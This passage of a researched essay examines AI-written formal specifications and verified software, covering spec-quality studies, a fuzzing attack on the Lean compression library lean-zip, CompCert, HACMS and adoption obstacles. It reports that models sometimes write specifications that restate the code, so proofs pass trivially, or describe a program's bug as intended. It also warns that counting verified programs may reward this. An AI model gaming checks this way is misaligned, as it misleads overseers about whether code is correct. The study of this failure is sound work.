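The job took people one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas Dalal says that experts often need ten times as long. This five- to tenfold saving is roughly what one would expect if specification had been 10 to 20 percent of the work and proofs now took people almost no time.

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of 14,936 specifications of short Java methods, nearly all written by language models and all accepted by a verifier. Of these, 22.7 percent placed no condition on the result, and only 35.6 percent both allowed most correct behaviour and ruled out most wrong outputs. One specification, for a method that swaps upper and lower case, required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so a method that turned every lower-case letter into A would have passed. Most of the models were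 old by late 2026, and newer agents did better once the researchers gave them feedback on which conditions were too weak or too strong.

The best model Yang and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview from late 2025, produced acceptable Rocq specifications for 46 of the 164 exercises. A specification counted as acceptable only if a model could prove that it agreed with every known input-output pair, often hundreds per exercise. The human experts' specifications passed that test for only 50 exercises. The low score therefore reflects the model's ability to write proofs more than the quality of its specifications, although 36 of its specifications weren't valid Rocq.

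Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, ran a test closer to real use. They gave three models a written requirement and a C program that failed to meet it, without mentioning the failure, and asked for a specification. The program should fail verification against a faithful specification. For about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs, each model produced a specification that automated tests classed as faithful. That share may be too low, because people who checked 50 of GPT-5.5's specifications by hand classed 15 as faithful, while the automated tests classed 7. The models also ran with extended reasoning switched off.

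Most of the other specifications were invalid, wrong or too complex to classify, and they wouldn't have led anyone to accept a faulty program. The dangerous specifications are those that the faulty program satisfies. They occurred for 4 percent of the programs with GPT-5.5 and 9 percent with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and more than half of them described the program's mistake as if it were intended.

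Another example from Wang and colleagues shows how a specification can be true but nearly worthless. A program had to count the cells in a diamond that grows by one ring at each step, and it correctly returned 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote a specification that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1. The proof succeeded at once because it compared the formula with itself. When GPT-5.5 was also given the requirement, its specification described how the diamond grows, and the verifier couldn't prove that the formula followed. Across 500 correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications passed verification 37 percent of the time when it was given only the code and 25 percent when it was given both. A team that judges agents by how many programs they verify may therefore be rewarding them for copying the code.

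At a September 2025 seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, one group of researchers warned of bias when the same model writes both the code and the specification, Chechik, Kang and colleagues report in *Specification Engineering*. The group wanted different models to check each other. Seminar participants couldn't agree on what counts as a specification.

Sometimes a specification omits the important property. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp describes agent-written security software in which a cryptographic encoder passed its proofs even though it worked for only one set of parameters. *Specula* (2026) reports that agents specifying a well-known protocol often fall back on the textbook properties, even where the implementation deliberately departs from them.

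In *SWE-Proof* (2026), agents resolved 85.0 percent of a set of real software issues without a formal specification and up to 96.2 percent when the researchers supplied a correct one. Writing their own specifications didn't help. Part of the gain from the supplied specifications may come from information missing from the original issue, since a correct specification describes what the repaired program must do.

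Agents can do much better on small tasks with expert guidance. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned experts' diagnoses of failed verifications into procedures for agents to follow. After two repairs, agents using these procedures had specified and verified all 164 HumanEval exercises, according to an AI audit. But the researchers developed the procedures on the same exercises, which are short and come with clear descriptions.

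Kleppmann's premise covers the work of writing a specification, but people also have to check that the specification matches what they intend. Pamela Zave of Princeton told the Dagstuhl seminar that 62 percent of the code in her formal model of network architecture is there only for such checks. None of these studies compares this effort with the effort of proof across ordinary software.

Some of the checking can be automated. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) runs AI-written specifications on inputs that people devised to break real solutions. But Lahiri points out in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that only the user can say whether a specification is right, and favours asking the user about concrete examples. For the sorting function, an agent could ask whether [1, 0, 1] should become [0, 0, 1], which a user could answer without being able to write the condition about counts.

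## From a proved component to a product people use

Kleppmann's fourth premise is that people can't review AI-generated code fast enough, so they need proofs that let them use it without reading it. He concludes that most developers will want proofs once they are cheap. Attacks on verified software can help test the premise. The conclusion is harder to test, but some verified software has been free for years, and its uptake suggests what besides cost holds developers back.

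### Attacks on a verified compression library

Kim Morrison had Claude write the compression library lean-zip in Lean. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports about 660 Claude sessions and 653 merged changes on the project between February and April 2026.

Its main theorem, that decompressing compressed data returns exactly the original, holds at every compression level for inputs smaller than one gibibyte (1,073,741,824 bytes). The size limit comes from Claude's proof, not from how compression works. The proof relied on fuel, as the CertiRocq proof did, and de Moura explains in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that Claude chose a limit that let the proof go through. In the version of the theorem in slides that the Lean project published in June 2026, the user can choose the limit.

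In April, Kiran Gopinathan set another Claude agent to attack the library, an experiment described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan first deleted the theorems and documentation, because an agent that knew about the proofs might have given up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which feed a program randomly altered inputs and check for crashes. They made 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but found two faults in software the proofs didn't cover.

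One was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program uses for jobs such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 to leave room for a header. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the machine can hold, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and let the program read far more data into them. A ZIP file of 156 bytes could trigger this overflow, which is the same mistake as in the faulty midpoint function. The runtime is part of the trusted base of every compiled Lean program, and the fault affected every version of Lean until Lean 4.29.1 (2026) fixed it on 14 April.

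The other fault was in the archive reader, which had no theorems. It took a file's size from the ZIP header and reserved that much memory without checking that the size was correct. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The clean result for the library's own code is good evidence for Lean but weaker evidence for the theorem. The fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors in any program. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer's account of writing a decompressor for another format, shows how Lean can require a proof that a block isn't empty before the program reads its first byte. The theorem rules out wrong output, which a search for crashes can easily miss, so a version of lean-zip without the theorem would probably have done about as well against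 the fuzzers.

### A test for wrong output

The compiler tests that Leroy quoted in his 2011 talk did look for wrong output. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was almost certainly wrong. They found faults in all 11 compilers they tested, including CompCert.

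Six of the CompCert faults were in its front end, the part that reads C code, and this part had no proof at the time. One of them could make a program treat −1 as greater than 1. Two more came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. They did no harm, because the assembler rejected the resulting code. Yang, Chen and colleagues found no bugs in the middle of CompCert, where the proof applied, though they found bugs in that part of every other compiler they tested. Leroy responded by extending the proof to more of the front end.

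John Regehr (2026), who helped create Csmith, called the lean-zip experiment very similar to his own. In both cases, the testers found faults only in code without proofs or in the trusted base. Regehr's compiler test is more impressive because the testers were looking for violations of the same property that Leroy had proved.

A developer can reasonably leave code unread if a strong theorem covers it, but somebody has to check which code it covers, and you can't tell that from the theorem alone. For example, nobody could have learned from lean-zip's main theorem that the archive reader was unproved. The theorem also sets no limit on time or memory, so a user would have to measure both.

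Even specialists argue about what "verified" covers. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* reported five vulnerabilities in a group of cryptographic libraries. According to Symbolic Software, CE Labs replied that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Both statements could be true if the vulnerabilities were in parts of the libraries that had no proofs.

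### Protecting a large system with a small proof

Proving all of a large system correct looks out of reach, though it would remove the problem of coverage. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* assumes that the effort of proof grows with the square of the amount of code. If a 10,000-line kernel takes eight person-years, Linux, which is 4,000 times as large at 40 million lines, would take 4,000² × 8 = 128 million person-years. AI that made the work a hundred times faster would still leave 1.28 million. The calculation extrapolates very far from a few projects, but it explains why verification researchers prefer to prove a small part that can protect the rest.

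DARPA's HACMS programme tried this on real vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes work on an open-source quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. A team of professional attackers assessed the vehicles before the work began and at the end of each phase. They had the source code and all the design documents, but no physical access during the attacks.

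| Stage | What the attackers were given | Result after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Vehicles, source code and documents | Serious weaknesses in every vehicle; they took over the quadcopter in flight |
| Phase 1, quadcopter | Source code and documents | They couldn't break in |
| Phase 2, both aircraft | The same, plus full control of Linux on board | They couldn't break in from outside, escape from Linux or disrupt the flight |

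In the first phase, the researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They wrote much of it, including the flight control, in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors. They also proved that the quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or comes from an unauthorised sender, and that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. These properties are much narrower than functional correctness for the whole aircraft.

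In the second phase, they added unverified software, because real products nearly always contain some. The mission and communications computer ran seL4, which divided it into two partitions. One held the security-critical code, including everything that communicated with the ground station, and the other held Linux and a camera application. The researchers gave the attackers administrator rights inside Linux, as if an earlier attack had succeeded there. During one flight the attackers destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. Boeing's engineers arranged the helicopter's software similarly, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

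The third phase added a proved component that keeps the helicopter inside a set area. In a demonstration, neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor malware preinstalled on a camera could make the helicopter leave the area.

Fisher and colleagues give no budget for HACMS, but its three phases were planned to last 18 months each, and seL4's proof was already done when the programme started. Quark, a research web browser on their list of verified systems, shows how little work the approach can take. A small proved layer controls what an unproved page-rendering engine may do, and writing the code and proof took half a person-year in total. This avoids Galois' objection that nobody can specify a browser, as long as the aim is to contain the browser's faults and not to display every page correctly.

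The attackers' failure "does not prove security", as Klein and colleagues point out, though it suggests the design's assumptions were realistic. The tests left out physical attacks and hardware faults, and jamming could still have cut the quadcopter off from its operator. When one part of a system fails, isolation protects only the other parts. The quadcopter could fly without its camera application, but a delivery drone that needs a camera to land could not. Isolating the most important part of a payroll system, the salary calculation, doesn't make its results correct.

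### Whether verified components add up to a reliable system

De Moura expects developers to build large systems from proved parts. He writes that if each component is proved against a shared specification, "the composition is guaranteed correct by construction". Anjana Rajan of Atalanta took the opposite view in a keynote at the 2026 seL4 Summit, arguing that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". In an online discussion of *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, one commenter said that failures of this kind, where correct parts form an unreliable system, are among the most common for verified code in production.

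Suppose an online shop has an order page and a payment service, each proved to meet its specification. The order page's specification requires it to send a payment request and send it again if no reply arrives within ten seconds. The payment service's specification requires it to charge the card once for every request. If the payment service takes twelve seconds to reply, the order page sends a second request and the customer pays twice.

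A shared specification of the interface could prevent this:

- The order page gives every order its own number and uses the same number when it repeats a request.
- The payment service charges each number at most once.

The people who verify the order page prove the first condition, and those who verify the payment service prove the second. Together, the two conditions imply that no customer pays twice for one order, and a proof checker can check that inference too. HACMS used a tool called AGREE for this kind of reasoning. Each component has a contract stating what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return.

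De Moura's claim therefore holds if the contracts cover every way one component can affect another. They must cover what the data means, what happens when a component fails or responds late, and how much memory and processor time each may use. In lean-zip, a contract for the runtime could have required n + 24 not to exceed the largest number the machine can represent. The archive reader would then have needed a proof that its requests never exceed that limit, and trying to prove this would have exposed the missing check.

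Somebody also has to state what the whole system should do. In the shop, that means thinking of double payments before they happen. Hillel Wayne says in *Why Specifications Don't Compose* that people usually write one specification for a whole system and rewrite its components from scratch each time, instead of reusing them as programmers reuse modules. AI was poor at this kind of work in 2025. When models wrote specifications for Dafny programs with several functions in the benchmark *Local Success Does Not Compose*, about 99 percent of the results were valid Dafny, but only about 7 percent passed verification. Agents have improved greatly since then.

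Isolating components makes their contracts easier to complete. Heiser argues that people can verify small components on seL4 separately because the kernel enforces the interfaces between them. A component can't overwrite another's memory, so the contract needn't cover that risk. But seL4's proofs don't rule out leaks through timing, and no kernel can control a faulty sensor or a confused operator. Rajan wants verification to extend to how whole systems behave in abnormal and hostile conditions, where these problems matter most.

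### Why free proofs have not been enough

An anecdote from Fisher and colleagues supports Kleppmann's view that culture is the last obstacle. An engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) wanted colleagues to try model checking, which searches a design's possible states for errors. He called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and avoided the term "formal methods", and the larger group adopted it.

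But culture doesn't fully explain why verified software that is already available isn't used more widely. seL4 is open source, so its users get the original proof free. But Heiser writes that most successful deployments have involved either seL4's creators or companies that hired several graduates of his university. The kernel comes without a file system, networking or device drivers, and few people know how to design a good system on top of it. He thinks new operating systems built on seL4 have now dealt with this problem.

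Other verified software has met different obstacles. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections. Its developers worked on it for ten years, but few people use it, partly because programs written for the popular OpenSSL library would need rewriting. Programs compiled with CompCert ran 12 percent slower than those compiled with GCC at a common optimisation setting, according to Fisher and colleagues. AI could help with both problems by adapting verified code to existing interfaces and proving more optimisations correct, but it is less likely to persuade a cautious water company to replace software that works.

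In his summit abstract, Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10 calls his field's remaining obstacles largely self-inflicted. He says verification researchers promised too much, built tools that are painful to use and barely work together, and stayed in the lab when customers needed support. Even with AI lowering the barrier to entry, he thinks wider use depends far more on helping customers whose systems keep changing than on stronger proofs. Kry10 sells that kind of help, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but Heiser's account of seL4 supports it.

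A panel at the same summit discussed a deadlock that a change in developers' attitudes would not break. Companies won't invest in better tools without a market, the market won't grow until regulators require verification, and regulators won't require it while the tools are immature and too few people are trained to use them. HACMS was supposed to reverse this by having military buyers demand proofs, so that companies would develop new skills and then use them in civilian products. It did lead to a clause in a US defence act, but Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, describes the clause as an instruction to the Department of Defense to study such methods, which falls far short of requiring them in purchases.

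### A change in European rules

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, may ease part of the deadlock. Manufacturers that follow an official standard under the Act can presume that their products comply with the Act. June Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation, found that the draft standard for operating systems, EN 304 626, didn't mention formal verification. Under that draft, the maker of a proved kernel would have had to produce weaker evidence as well, such as results from a tool that searches for memory errors.

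Andronick proposed three additions to the standard, and the drafters accepted them all. They use formal verification to establish functional correctness, integrity (no unauthorised changes to data) and confidentiality. When she wrote her summit abstract in 2026, the standard was still being finalised and nobody had asked for changes to her text. The standard lists measures that manufacturers can use to meet its requirements, so the additions appear to reward companies that have proofs without forcing others to produce them. Fisher and colleagues suggest a stronger incentive. If companies had to pay for the damage their faulty code causes, proofs might become a very good investment.

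### What mainstream use would look like

Large companies use verified software in 2026. AWS has verified Cedar, which decides who may access what. AWS also uses proved code to add the random noise that protects people's privacy in shared data. The proof of the noise code is more than 12,000 lines of Lean, and the code is over twice as fast as a well-known alternative for one common kind of noise. Microsoft is verifying its main cryptographic library as engineers rewrite it in Rust. "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," Son Ho of that project says in Lean's slides. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in mass-produced electric cars since 2024.

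The same slides list more than 250,000 installations of Lean's editor extensions and 9,000 GitHub repositories that depend on Lean. These figures can't show whether software verification is mainstream, because Lean is still used mainly for mathematics and GitHub hosts hundreds of millions of repositories. The industrial examples are mostly the kinds of software that specialists were already verifying before AI, such as cryptography and kernels.

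Better evidence would be the share of new code that companies release with machine-checked proofs, and what those proofs establish. That code would have to include ordinary business software written by teams without a verification specialist, and the proofs would have to survive routine changes. Facebook reached something like this years ago with a much weaker method. Its tool Infer checked each proposed change in under ten minutes, and developers had to deal with any problems it reported before submitting their code. But Infer looked for only a few kinds of error, such as leaked resources.

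The ImperialViolet decompressor suggests that proving stronger properties could soon become part of ordinary programming work. Several AI models could each prove four properties of the program's decoding table in about 20 minutes, including that every entry leads to a valid next one. The models had to alter the code to make it easier to prove, and the finished program ran ten times slower than the standard tool. Its author was excited but noted that hardly anyone had tried this on everyday software, where one change to a strict type can force changes throughout a program.
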